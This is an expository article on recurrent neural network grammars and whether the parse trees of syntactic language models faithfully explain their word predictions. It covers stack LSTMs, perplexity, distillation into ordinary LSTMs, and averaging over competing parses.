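# Do the parse trees built by syntactic language models explain their predictions?

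## How a recurrent neural network grammar generates a sentence

A syntactic language model predicts a text one word at a time while dividing it into nested phrases. These phrases form a parse tree, and the model conditions each new word on the part of the tree built so far. The best-known model of this kind is the recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues introduced in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2016). Ordinary language models work from the words alone. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) points out that any syntax in such a model is implicit, and that it is hard to tell which reading of a sentence the model is using. An RNNG outputs its tree, but whether the tree explains the prediction of the next word depends on how the model uses it in the computation, since earlier words may also influence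 the prediction in ways the tree does not show.

### Predicting words

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", for example, "blue" and "clear" are likely and "refrigerator" is not (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). Multiplying the probabilities of successive words, each given all the words before it, gives the probability of the whole text.

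The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context. In base 2, surprisal is measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a word that is certain has 0. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, trace the use of surprisal in reading research to John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008, who proposed that readers slow down on words with high surprisal. Hale computed his probabilities with a parser, so this use of surprisal involved parse trees from the start.

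Perplexity condenses the surprisals of a whole text into one number. For a text of N words it is the inverse of the text's probability, with the Nth root taken to cancel the effect of length:

perplexity = P(w_1 … w_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity equals 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, and lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that assigns equal probability to all three has a perplexity of 3 on any text. Another model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue", each "red" has a surprisal of about 0.32 bits and "blue" about 3.32. The average is 0.92 bits, which gives a perplexity of 1.89. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely words that would produce the same average uncertainty.

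Real text is harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the trigram model, which used the previous two words, had 109. Perplexity can only be used to compare models with the same vocabulary, and it also varies with the amount of training text.

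### Phrases, trees and an older model that used them

A phrase, or constituent, is a group of words that behaves as a unit. In Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, the evidence for "three parties from Brooklyn" is that the whole group can stand before a verb such as "arrive", just as "they" can, while "from" on its own cannot. A group built around a noun is a noun phrase (NP), and a verb together with what belongs to it is a verb phrase (VP). Phrases nest inside larger phrases, up to the sentence (S), and a parse tree records the nesting. Brackets do the same job on one line:

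(S (NP The hungry cat) (VP meows) .)

Just before the network generates "meows", it has built the partial parse "(S (NP The hungry cat) (VP", in which the noun phrase is finished and the sentence and verb phrase are still open.

The use of such brackets for prediction predates neural language models. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Language Modeling* (Chelba and Jelinek, 1998) gives the example of a sentence that begins "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents" and continues with "after". A trigram model predicts "after" from "7 cents" alone, though "ended" is plainly the better clue. Chelba and Jelinek's structured language model builds a partial parse from left to right and identifies the main word, or headword, of each of the largest phrases finished so far. Just before "after", the two most recent headwords are "contract" and "ended". The model predicts the next word from those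 two headwords and their labels, and it assigns a joint probability P(W, T) to the words W and the tree T. After training on about a million words, it reached a perplexity of 158, against 167 for a trigram model trained on the same text. A mixture of the two models had a perplexity 11 per cent lower than that of the trigram model.

In this model, the parse selects two earlier words, and the word predictor receives only those words and their labels. Chelba and Jelinek note that if every tree branched to the right and all labels were the same, the parse would always select the last two words, and the model would be a trigram model. An RNNG replaces the two selected words with learned vectors, which makes it harder to state exactly what the parse does.

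### Three actions and a stack

An RNNG has a set of phrase labels, a vocabulary and the parameters of its neural networks. It has no list of grammar rules; whatever rules it follows are implicit in the parameters. It produces a sentence and its tree together, from the top of the tree down and from left to right, through a sequence of actions of three types:

- NT(X) opens a phrase with the label X. The letters stand for "nonterminal", the technical name for a label such as NP.
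- GEN(x) generates the word x inside the phrase opened most recently.
- REDUCE closes that phrase.

The model uses a stack, a buffer and an action history. The stack holds the partial parse, and the model adds and removes items only at the top. NT(X) adds an open label to the stack, and GEN(x) adds a word. REDUCE removes items up to and including the nearest open label, then adds a single item that represents the finished phrase. The buffer holds the generated words in order and the action history holds every action so far, so both only grow.

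Two restrictions keep the brackets well formed. GEN needs at least one open phrase, and REDUCE needs an open phrase that already contains something. Generation stops when the stack holds one finished phrase and nothing else. Dyer and colleagues work through the sequence below for "The hungry cat meows." Each row gives an action and the resulting stack, with dots between items and the top on the right.

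| Step | Action just taken | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | (empty) |
| 1 | NT(S) | (S |
| 2 | NT(NP) | (S · (NP |
| 3 | GEN(The) | (S · (NP · The |
| 4 | GEN(hungry) | (S · (NP · The · hungry |
| 5 | GEN(cat) | (S · (NP · The · hungry · cat |
| 6 | REDUCE | (S · (NP The hungry cat) |
| 7 | NT(VP) | (S · (NP The hungry cat) · (VP |
| 8 | GEN(meows) | (S · (NP The hungry cat) · (VP · meows |
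| 9 | REDUCE | (S · (NP The hungry cat) · (VP meows) |
| 10 | GEN(.) | (S · (NP The hungry cat) · (VP meows) · . |
| 11 | REDUCE | (S (NP The hungry cat) (VP meows) .) |

At step 0 no phrase is open, so the model must open one. At step 1 it could generate a word directly under S, but it opens a noun phrase instead, and the next three actions fill that phrase. The stack then holds five items. REDUCE removes "cat", "hungry", "The" and the open label "(NP", and puts back one item for the whole phrase, which leaves two. NT(VP) opens a verb phrase before the model has generated a verb, so the open label "(VP" is on top of the stack when the model generates "meows". A second REDUCE closes the verb phrase. The model then generates the full stop, which counts as a word and belongs directly to S, and the last REDUCE closes the sentence.

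At step 7, the buffer contains "The hungry cat", the action history contains the seven actions from NT(S) to NT(VP), and the stack has three items. Hale, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Syntax in Human Encephalography with Beam Search*, compared the RNNG with a stripped-down version that represents the partial parse as a string of separate symbols. At the same point in the sentence, that string has seven symbols: two open labels, three words, a closing bracket and another open label. Both notations describe the same tree, but an RNNG has already turned the noun phrase into one object by the time it predicts the verb.

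### From the stack to a probability

At each step the model summarises its three data structures in three vectors, joins them end to end and computes a single state vector:

u_t = tanh(W[o_t; s_t; h_t] + c)

Here o_t summarises the buffer, s_t the stack and h_t the action history. The matrix W and the vector c are learned parameters, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. When the model is about to generate "meows", o_t summarises the words "The", "hungry" and "cat", s_t summarises an open sentence, a finished noun phrase and an open verb phrase, and h_t summarises seven actions. The buffer contains no brackets, so the prediction uses the three words as a plain sequence as well as the noun phrase on the stack.

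The state vector u_t determines the probability of the next action. Each action a has a learned vector r_a and a constant b_a, and its score is r_a · u_t + b_a. The model exponentiates the scores and divides each by the sum over all permitted actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1 and forbidden actions have probability 0. To generate a word, the model first chooses GEN over the other types of action, then chooses the word using the same u_t. To save computation, it chooses the word in two stages, first a class of words and then a word within that class. At step 7 the open verb phrase is still empty, which rules out REDUCE, so the model can only generate a word or open another phrase. The probability of "meows" at that step is the probability of generating a word times the probability that the word is "meows".

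For a sentence x with the tree y, the joint probability is the product over all n actions:

p(x, y) = p(a_1) × p(a_2 | a_1) × … × p(a_n | a_1, …, a_{n−1})

The product in the example has eleven factors: three openings, five words and three closings. It is well defined because each tree corresponds to exactly one sequence of actions, which builds the tree from top to bottom and left to right. The product is the probability of the words together with one particular tree. The probability of the words alone is the sum of such products over all the trees the words could have, and Dyer and colleagues estimate this sum by sampling.

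In a probabilistic context-free grammar, an older formalism, each rule (say, that a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase) has a fixed probability, and the probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. A reader with the tree and the rule table can calculate it by hand. This works because the grammar assumes that what happens inside a phrase depends only on the phrase's label. An RNNG drops that assumption. Each of its decisions depends on u_t, which can carry information from anywhere in the sentence so far. Dyer and colleagues present this as a strength of the model, and it is one for prediction, but it limits the tree's value as an explanation because the tree shows the steps of the derivation without their probabilities.

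### How the stack returns to an earlier state

The summaries come from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence of vectors one at a time and update an internal state after each. The stack uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose state includes a memory cell. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new input to add. A standard recurrent network is enough for the buffer and the action history, since nothing is ever removed from them. But REDUCE removes items from the stack, and an ordinary LSTM cannot undo an input once it has changed the state.

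Dyer, Ballesteros and colleagues had solved this problem for a parser a year earlier, in *Transition-Based Dependency Parsing with Stack Long Short-Term Memory* (2015). Their stack LSTM stores every state it computes and keeps a pointer to the current one. To add an item, it computes a new state from the current state and the item's vector, stores the new state with a link back to its predecessor, and moves the pointer to it. To remove an item, it only moves the pointer back along the link, which restores the earlier summary of the stack without erasing or recomputing anything.

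The noun phrase in the example shows the consequence. Let s_1 be the summary of the stack at step 1, when it holds only "(S". Four more items take it to s_5. REDUCE removes those four, and the pointer is back at s_1. The model then adds one vector, v, for the finished phrase:

s_6 = LSTM(s_1, v)

*Effective Batching for Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Noji and Oseki, 2021) gives this update for a version of the model that has only the stack. The summary no longer uses the states s_2 to s_5. Since s_1 was computed before the first word, any information about "The hungry cat" that the stack contributes to the prediction of "meows" has to come through v. If v preserves nothing about "hungry", then s_6 contains nothing about it either. Items deeper in the stack are not lost in this way, because an LSTM can learn to carry information up from any depth, although the summary tends to reflect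 the items near the top most strongly.

### How a phrase becomes one vector

The composition step produces the phrase vector v. The model computes it with a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of LSTMs that go through the same items in opposite directions. For the noun phrase in the example, one takes in the vectors for NP, "The", "hungry" and "cat", and the other takes in NP, "cat", "hungry" and "The". Dyer and colleagues put the label first both times so that the network has information about the type of phrase, and therefore the sort of main word to identify, before it processes the contents. The model joins the two final states end to end, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector and applies tanh.

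The resulting phrase vector can be used wherever a word vector can, so the composition function can take its own outputs as inputs. When the last REDUCE closes the sentence, the function combines the label S, the phrase vectors for "The hungry cat" and "meows", and the vector for the full stop. It no longer has access to the individual words of the noun phrase, only to the vector that replaced them.

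Dyer and colleagues found several pre-2016 methods of composing phrases unsuitable. Some could combine only two parts at a time, but a phrase in an RNNG can have any number of children. Others accepted any number but made poor use of the phrase's label. The design of the bidirectional LSTM doesn't dictate what a phrase vector should keep. An RNNG learns this from its training data, whereas a structured language model passes on one headword by rule. The printed tree shows a phrase's label and words but not its vector.

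### Training on annotated trees

An RNNG is trained on a treebank, a collection of sentences paired with parse trees, which usually come from an automatic parser and are then corrected by linguists. Each tree has one correct sequence of actions, which Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) call the oracle in *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?* Training adjusts all the parameters, including those of the composition function, to make the oracle sequences as probable as possible. The labels and the shape of the trees therefore come from the annotators. An RNNG can also be trained on uncorrected trees, as Hale and colleagues did with parser output for eleven chapters of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Dyer and colleagues mention that one could in principle train the model without any trees, but they did not try it.

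The English data came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text, and contained 39,831 sentences with about 950,000 words and punctuation marks. After an error in the first version of the code was corrected, the RNNG had a perplexity of 105.2 on the test sentences, compared with 113.4 for an LSTM language model without trees and 169.3 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences. The RNNG's advantage over the LSTM was about a tenth of a bit per word. In Chinese the advantage was nearly half a bit, with perplexities of 148.5 and 207.3. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of building trees, since the RNNG had learned from annotated trees and the LSTM only from words.

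These models and corpora were very small by present standards, partly because the design made training slow. Graphics processors are fast when they can perform the same operation on many sentences at once, but the order of operations in an RNNG depends on the shape of each tree, so one sentence may need a REDUCE while another needs a GEN. Noji and Oseki found a way to group the operations across sentences, which made training about six times as fast as with the existing implementation. In 2021 they used this method to train an RNNG on roughly 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia, about a hundred times as much text as the original model had.

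## What it means for a parse to explain a prediction

An explanation of a prediction is faithful if it reports what produced the prediction, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often treat these as one property. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, along with an explanation of how the program reached it. If the explanation is false, it does more harm when it is more convincing.

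For a parse, plausibility usually means agreement with the trees that linguists draw. The standard measure of parsing accuracy is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the model's phrases that appear in the linguists' tree and the share of the linguists' phrases that the model found. A model can get a high F1 without using its parse to predict the next word. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement and human-made answers in tests of faithfulness, partly because an explanation has to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. In "The old man the boats", for example, "man" is the verb. A model that closes a noun phrase after "The old man" will expect a verb next and give "the" a low probability. If the model uses its parse to predict the next word, the incorrect tree explains that low probability.

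Grammatical competence is also separate from whether a parse explains a prediction. A typical test compares "The farmer the parents love swims" with "The farmer the parents love swim", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Because the test uses only sentence probabilities, it can be applied to models that build no trees.

### Influence, routing and sufficiency

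The phrase "what actually produced the prediction" is still imprecise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is not fully specified until someone states what the explanation is meant to establish about the model. They show that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out a few words of the input. The first keeps only those words and records how far the probability of the model's answer falls, and a smaller fall is better. The second deletes those words, and a larger fall is better. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9. With only the words from explanation A, the probability is 0.85, and without them it is 0.8. For explanation B, the figures are 0.6 and 0.3. Explanation A is better on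 the first measure, which tests whether the chosen words are sufficient for the answer, while explanation B is better on the second, which tests whether they are necessary.

Claims about parses need the same care. Let w stand for the words so far, y for the partial parse just before the next word, and p(next | w, y) for the model's probabilities for that word. The weakest claim is influence: changing the parse changes the prediction. It holds if, for some words w, there are two partial parses y and y′ such that

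p(next | w, y) ≠ p(next | w, y′)

To test for influence, an experimenter keeps the words fixed and substitutes another parse. If no substitution changes the prediction, the parse has no influence on it. A shift from 0.20 to 0.21 on one sentence would be enough to establish influence, so the size of the effect matters more than its existence. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that write out their reasoning, includes influence in its definition of faithfulness. It counts reasoning as faithful only if the reasoning and the answer express consistent positions, and if inserting contrary reasoning changes the position of the later reasoning or of the answer.

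Routing is a claim about paths: earlier words act on the prediction only along the paths that the parse lays down. In an RNNG, each finished phrase on the stack has one phrase vector. Let v_1, …, v_k be the vectors for the items on the stack, each computed only from what that item contains. Routing then requires

p(next | w, y) = f_y(v_1, …, v_k)

where f_y is a function that may depend on the parse but has no other access to the words. After "The hungry cat", an experimenter could replace "hungry" with "sleepy" everywhere in the network but keep the old vector for the noun phrase. If the prediction of the verb changes, the word has reached it through a side channel. The original RNNG breaks this condition by design, because its buffer supplies the same words as a plain sequence.

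A claim of routing is useful only if it includes the claim that the parse influences the prediction. A model could, for example, compute phrase vectors by adding up word vectors and summarise the stack by adding up phrase vectors. Every word would pass through the tree, but any tree over the same words would give the same total and therefore the same prediction.

Influence can also occur without routing, as research on image classifiers shows. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict readable concepts and then predict the answer from the concepts alone. For example, one might recognise whiskers and a tail and conclude that the picture shows a cat. Later designs improved accuracy by adding a side channel that carries further information from the image. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra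 (2025) measured reliance on that channel by replacing its contents with values independent of the image and counting how many predictions stayed the same. Networks trained only for accuracy relied on it heavily. Some did so even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts contain everything needed and the networks were flexible enough to use it. Debot and Marra also point out that a network can respond well when someone corrects its concepts while much of the relevant information still travels through the side channel. By the same reasoning, a successful intervention on a parse would not show whether routing occurs.

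Sufficiency is the strongest of the three claims: the visible parse is enough to derive the prediction. It needs a careful statement, because a printed tree includes the words. Anyone with the whole tree has the model's entire input, so the prediction trivially depends on nothing else. The claim has content only once someone specifies which part of the tree a reader is to use. Call that part r(y). Sufficiency then requires

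p(next | w, y) = g(r(y))

where g is a rule that the reader can apply. Chelba and Jelinek's structured language model comes close to this by construction: r(y) is the last two headwords with their labels, and its word predictor receives nothing else. To refute sufficiency, an experimenter looks for two contexts that share r(y) but lead to different predictions. If r(y) consists only of brackets and phrase labels, "The hungry cat" and "The hungry cats" are such a pair. Both give a finished NP followed by an open VP, but a competent model should favour "meows" after the singular and "meow" after the plural. An RNNG that gets agreement right therefore can't satisfy sufficiency for brackets and labels alone.

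Routing can hold where sufficiency fails, because a component may carry more information than its name suggests. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) observe in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training these models requires the part of the network assigned to a concept to contain that concept, but does not stop it from containing other things. In the worst case, it could encode the whole input. They add a training penalty that discourages each part from keeping anything its concept does not account for. An ordinary RNNG has no such penalty, so the vector for a phrase labeled NP may hold any detail of the phrase that helps with later predictions.

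### The argument from design

It is tempting to accept an RNNG's tree as an explanation because of the way the model works. Stated in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The model conditions each word on the parse.
2. What a model conditions on causes its output.
3. The parse is readable.
4. Therefore the parse explains the output.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Syntactic Guidance for Neural Text Generation*, make a similar argument for a system that translates and paraphrases. The system starts with a label for the whole text and expands it level by level until only words remain. They argue that because people can inspect every expansion, they can interpret the generation process and trace an error to a particular expansion. But the network that fills in each phrase also receives the whole source sentence, and inspecting the expansions does not show how much that sentence,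 rather than the tree, affected the output.

Premise 1 is true of an RNNG, since the stack feeds into the state vector that determines the probabilities. But conditioning on something, in the mathematical sense, only means taking it as an argument of a function, and a function's value need not depend on every argument. A model with p(next | w, y) = p(next | w) for every parse y still satisfies premise 1. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general rule, though it probably holds for a trained network, because learned weights rarely cancel an input exactly. If it does, the two premises together imply that the parse influences the prediction, but not by how much.

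Evidence that earlier words influence the prediction through the parse does not establish routing, because they may also influence it by another path. To establish routing, researchers also need to show that no connection from earlier words to the next one bypasses the parse. They can check the network's design for such connections, or remove the suspect ones and see how the predictions change.

In premises 1 and 2, "the parse" refers to the vectors on the stack, which the network computes with, but in premise 3 it refers to brackets and labels, which a person can read. To establish sufficiency, the argument therefore needs another premise, that the vectors contribute nothing to the prediction beyond what the brackets and labels show. Nothing in the design of an RNNG establishes this premise. Jacovi and Goldberg give the general advice that claims of inherent interpretability should be verified,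 and they cite attention as a precedent. Many researchers had taken attention weights, which a network applies to the parts of its input, as explanations before tests cast doubt on them.

Even if a network's prediction must pass through something readable, that does not show how the network uses it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor receives only those. The selector could encode the answer in the positions of the words, for instance by picking words near the start for a good review and near the end for a bad one. The predictor could then rely on position rather than on what the words mean, as a reader would assume it does. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the classifier's decision from the positions alone. For one system on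 film reviews, it was right about 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in the design prevented it from doing so.

A parse could carry signals of this kind too. When an RNNG opens a verb phrase after "The hungry cat", it greatly narrows what the next word can be. The tree shows that choice but not the basis for it, which is in the same state vector that produces the words. A parse may therefore explain the word given the tree without explaining why the model chose that tree.

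Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, found a clear mismatch between the readable steps of neural module networks and their actual computation. These networks translate a sentence into a small program and run it on a text or image. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, selects the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. On a task that required judging sentences about pairs of images, one such network was right 71.2 per cent of the time. But the objects picked out by its intermediate steps matched those marked by human annotators with an F1 of only 0.11, out of a possible 0.89. Its counting module had access to the visual features, so it could do the finding and selecting itself. The word vectors also carried context. In "red car", the vector for "car" includes information about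 the colour, so a step meant to find all cars may find only the red ones. Using a simpler counting module, word vectors without context and separate training for the finding and selecting steps raised the F1 to 0.47 but lowered accuracy to 68.7 per cent. Because the F1 scores compare the network's steps with human annotations, they are not pure measures of faithfulness by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the failure as one of naming, because the program correctly shows which modules run and in what order, but the modules do not do what their names suggest.

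### A model that ignores its own trees

An imaginary model can test these definitions. It combines an ordinary LSTM language model, which predicts each word from the earlier words alone, with an excellent left-to-right parser, which predicts where phrases open and close. Together they assign a joint probability to a sentence and its tree, so the combination formally counts as a syntactic language model. Its trees are correct, and its grammar is as good as the LSTM's. But for any words w and any two parses y and y′, p(next | w, y) = p(next | w, y′), so the trees don't influence the word predictions or explain any of them.

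This model would score well on parsing accuracy and grammatical tests. It would also pass a check that its trees and words fit together, because both depend on the earlier words. After "The hungry cat", the parser opens a verb phrase and the LSTM independently gives verbs a high probability. An observer who only watches the model run will see verb phrases followed by verbs, just as in a model that uses its parse to predict words. Substituting a different parse would distinguish the two, because only the model that uses its parse would change its predictions.

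A measure of faithfulness should be able to tell two such models apart, but measures that go by that name may not. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited language models so that pairs of them gave the same answer for different reasons. In one example, both models should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one because it was edited to have Berlin as the capital and the other because it was edited to have London. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to only one of them. Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on cases like this, and all of them often failed to beat random guessing. Measures that gave a continuous score did better than those that gave a yes or no. The explanations were ordinary sentences, so the figures do not apply to parses, but a proposed test for parses can be checked in the same way.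 It should first succeed on a pair of models whose use of the parse is known.

Large language models sometimes come close to the imaginary case with other kinds of structure. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write an intermediate structure, such as a marking checklist or a step-by-step trace of a computer program, before giving an answer. In each task, a fixed rule derives the answer from the structure. They then edited the structure, kept the original question in the prompt and asked for the answer again. On fact-checking, the models' answers followed from the checklist in 72 per cent of cases on average before the edit, but in only 49 per cent both before and after it. On program tracing, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave answers that followed from the trace in 74 per cent of cases before the edit, but in only 16 per cent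 both before and after it. It could apparently work out the answer from the program itself, which was still in the prompt.

Part of the shortfall arose because some models were bad at applying the rule to the edited structure, for example at adding up marks. When Somov and colleagues had eight of the models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, the gap between the two counts fell below three percentage points in most cases. The tool computes the answer from the structure alone, so at that stage the structure is sufficient by construction, much as the two headwords are in Chelba and Jelinek's model. A weak response to an edited parse could likewise mean either that the network doesn't use the parse or that it uses the parse badly.

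### An LSTM that learned from an RNNG

The second case is a real model with good grammar and no tree. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation*, trained an ordinary LSTM to imitate an RNNG. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher was an RNNG that had only the stack, trained on 600,000 sentences of Wikipedia with trees from an automatic parser. That was about a fifth of the available text, since training it on everything would have taken more than a month. The student had no stack and received no trees. At each position, it learned from the correct next word and from the teacher's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary:

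loss = −[α Σ_x t(x) log q(x) + (1 − α) log q(x*)]

Here t(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the word x, x* is the word that actually came next, and α sets the balance between the two sources.

After "Parts of the river valley", for example, the next word in the text is "have". From that word alone, the student learns about one verb in one context. An RNNG that has learned agreement will also give fairly high probability to other plural verbs, such as "are" and "meander", and little to "has" or "is". From these probabilities, the student can learn about a class of verbs at a single position, without access to the phrase structure behind them.

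Kuncoro and colleagues tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. The pairs cover subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context. They also trained a control student with another LSTM as its teacher, to check whether imitation helps regardless of which model is the teacher. The table gives averages over ten training runs. People scored 0.88 on the whole set.

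| Model | Training text | Perplexity | Agreement | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | one fifth | 94.54 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| LSTM taught by RNNG | one fifth | 93.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| RNNG (the teacher) | one fifth | 92.30 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | all | 53.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| LSTM taught by LSTM | all | 54.64 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| LSTM taught by RNNG | all | 56.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

When trained on all the text, the RNNG's student scored higher on grammar than both the ordinary LSTM and its teacher. Its perplexity was slightly worse than the ordinary LSTM's, so the gain in grammar did not come from better prediction overall. Imitation alone explains little of the gain, since the control student improved by only one point out of a hundred, while the RNNG's student improved by four.

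The student computes only p(next | w). Someone could draw a correct tree over each of its sentences, but replacing that tree would leave every probability unchanged. The student's grammatical behaviour did improve, though, by copying a model that does have a tree. So an improvement on these tests doesn't prove that a model uses a tree, even when the improvement comes from a syntactic model. An RNNG's own scores don't prove it either. They are what one would expect if the RNNG used its parse, but a different mechanism can produce some of the same behaviour.

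The student may still have learned a tree of its own, held in its internal state. Kuncoro and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label of the phrase two levels above each word from the LSTM's internal state. It was right 83 per cent of the time for the student and 74 per cent for the ordinary LSTM. They concluded that the student tracks more of the hierarchy as it processes a sentence. But a classifier can find information in a network that the network does not use for prediction. Even if the student does use this information, it does not output the structure, so the result does not support treating a printed parse as an explanation.

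A stronger reply is that the student fell well short of the teacher. On the smaller training set, the teacher scored 0.95 on agreement and the student 0.84. In sentences like the one about the farmer and the parents, where a relative clause without "that" separates subject and verb, the teacher scored 0.93 and the student 0.61. A gap that large is some evidence that the RNNG's structure helps it, though the comparison doesn't show whether the help comes from the displayed tree, the composition of phrases or training on annotated sentences. The comparison also has a weakness, because when training the student, the researchers saved computation by calculating the teacher's probabilities from a single tree per sentence, which the automatic parser had built from the whole sentence. Those probabilities may therefore have contained some information about later words, which neither model would have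 when predicting a new sentence from left to right.

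## Which parse explains a word when the model weighs many

An RNNG follows a single parse when it generates text, but when it assigns probabilities to unbracketed text that someone else wrote, several partial parses may fit the same words. Each parse may give the next word a different probability, and the model's actual prediction is an average over them. Influence, routing and sufficiency, however, are all claims about the prediction under one given parse.

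### A weighted average

Timkey and colleagues use sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset". After "lamb", most readers assume that the girl did the feeding. The word "was" shows that someone fed the lamb to the girl. Just before "was", the two readings correspond to different partial parses:

(S (NP The girl) (VP fed (NP the lamb)

(S (NP (NP The girl) (VP fed (NP the lamb))) (VP

Let s stand for a partial parse, w for the words so far and y for the tree of a whole sentence. The probability of the next word is then

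p(next | w) = Σ_s p(next | w, s) p(s | w)

This sum over parses is called marginalisation. The weight p(s | w) is the joint probability of s and the words, divided by the sum of the joint probabilities for all partial parses of the same words. Each joint probability includes the probability of choosing to generate another word next.

The table applies the formula to "was", with invented figures and only two parses.

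| Reading | Weight | Probability of "was" | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The girl did the feeding | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 | 1% |
| Someone fed the lamb to the girl | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 99% |

The total probability of "was" is about 0.0101, a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Someone who asks for the model's parse at this point will normally get the one with a weight of 0.95, but that parse supplies only 1 per cent of the probability of "was". It is the wrong explanation of why the model treated the word as possible, though it helps explain why the probability was not higher. The probability of "was" would be 0.2 with only the less likely parse and 0.0001 with only the more likely one.

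The explanation also depends on the word being predicted. If both parses gave "and" a probability of 0.1, they would contribute 95 and 5 per cent of its total probability, the same as their weights. In the same context, therefore, one parse can explain the probability of one possible next word while a different parse explains that of another.

By Bayes' rule, the shares in the last column are also the new weights of the two parses once the model has processed "was":

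p(s | w, next) = p(next | w, s) p(s | w) / p(next | w)

The effect also occurs with less extreme figures. In *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026) simulate a case where two structures have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and give the word probabilities of 0.004 and 0.5, respectively. The less likely structure still contributes 97 per cent of the word's total probability.

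### Three trees for one sentence

The partial parse with the most weight when the model predicted a word can differ from the best parse of the finished sentence. In the example, the finished tree puts "fed the lamb" inside the subject. The part of that tree before "was" is the right explanation for "was", but probably not for "lamb". When the model predicted "lamb", most of the weight was presumably on the parse in which the girl did the feeding. The two parses differ even before the first word, because an RNNG builds trees from the top down. It has to open two noun phrases before "The" for the finished tree, but only one for the other parse.

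Using the finished tree can also make a model's predictions look better than they are, because later words helped to select it. In his thesis, *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, Chelba gives this caveat about some early perplexity results, which depended on trees drawn by annotators who could see the whole sentence.

Sometimes the tree on the page comes from a second network that does not predict words at all. Researchers use such networks because they cannot calculate the sum over parses exactly. Kim, Rush and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, give the number of trees for a sentence of T words if every phrase has two parts and no label:

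(2T − 2)! / (T! (T − 1)!)

That makes 4,862 trees for ten words and about 343 billion for 24. The original RNNG allows even more, because its phrases have labels and a phrase can consist of just one other phrase, which can itself consist of just one other. With a probabilistic context-free grammar, a program can still sum over all the trees efficiently by computing the sum for each stretch of words once and reusing it in every larger tree. This method doesn't work for an RNNG, because each decision may depend on everything before it.

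### Importance sampling

Dyer and colleagues estimated the probability of a whole sentence from a sample of its trees. The trees came from a discriminative parser, a network much like the RNNG except that it takes a finished sentence as input and predicts only the tree. At every step it has access to the words still to come. For each sampled tree, the RNNG computes the joint probability p(x, y) of the sentence and the tree. Dividing this by q(y | x), the probability that the parser gave the tree, yields a ratio, and the estimate is the average ratio over N samples:

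p(x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i p(x, y_i) / q(y_i | x)

Dividing each tree's joint probability by the probability that the parser proposes it corrects for the parser's preferences. Suppose a sentence has two trees with joint probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002, so that p(x) is 0.008. A parser that proposes the first tree 90 per cent of the time produces a ratio of 0.0067 for that tree and 0.02 for the other, which averages 0.008 over many samples. A parser that proposes each tree half the time produces ratios of 0.012 and 0.004, which also average 0.008. The choice of parser therefore affects the estimate only when there are few samples. In ten draws from the first parser, the second tree has a 35 per cent chance of never turning up, which would make the estimate too low.

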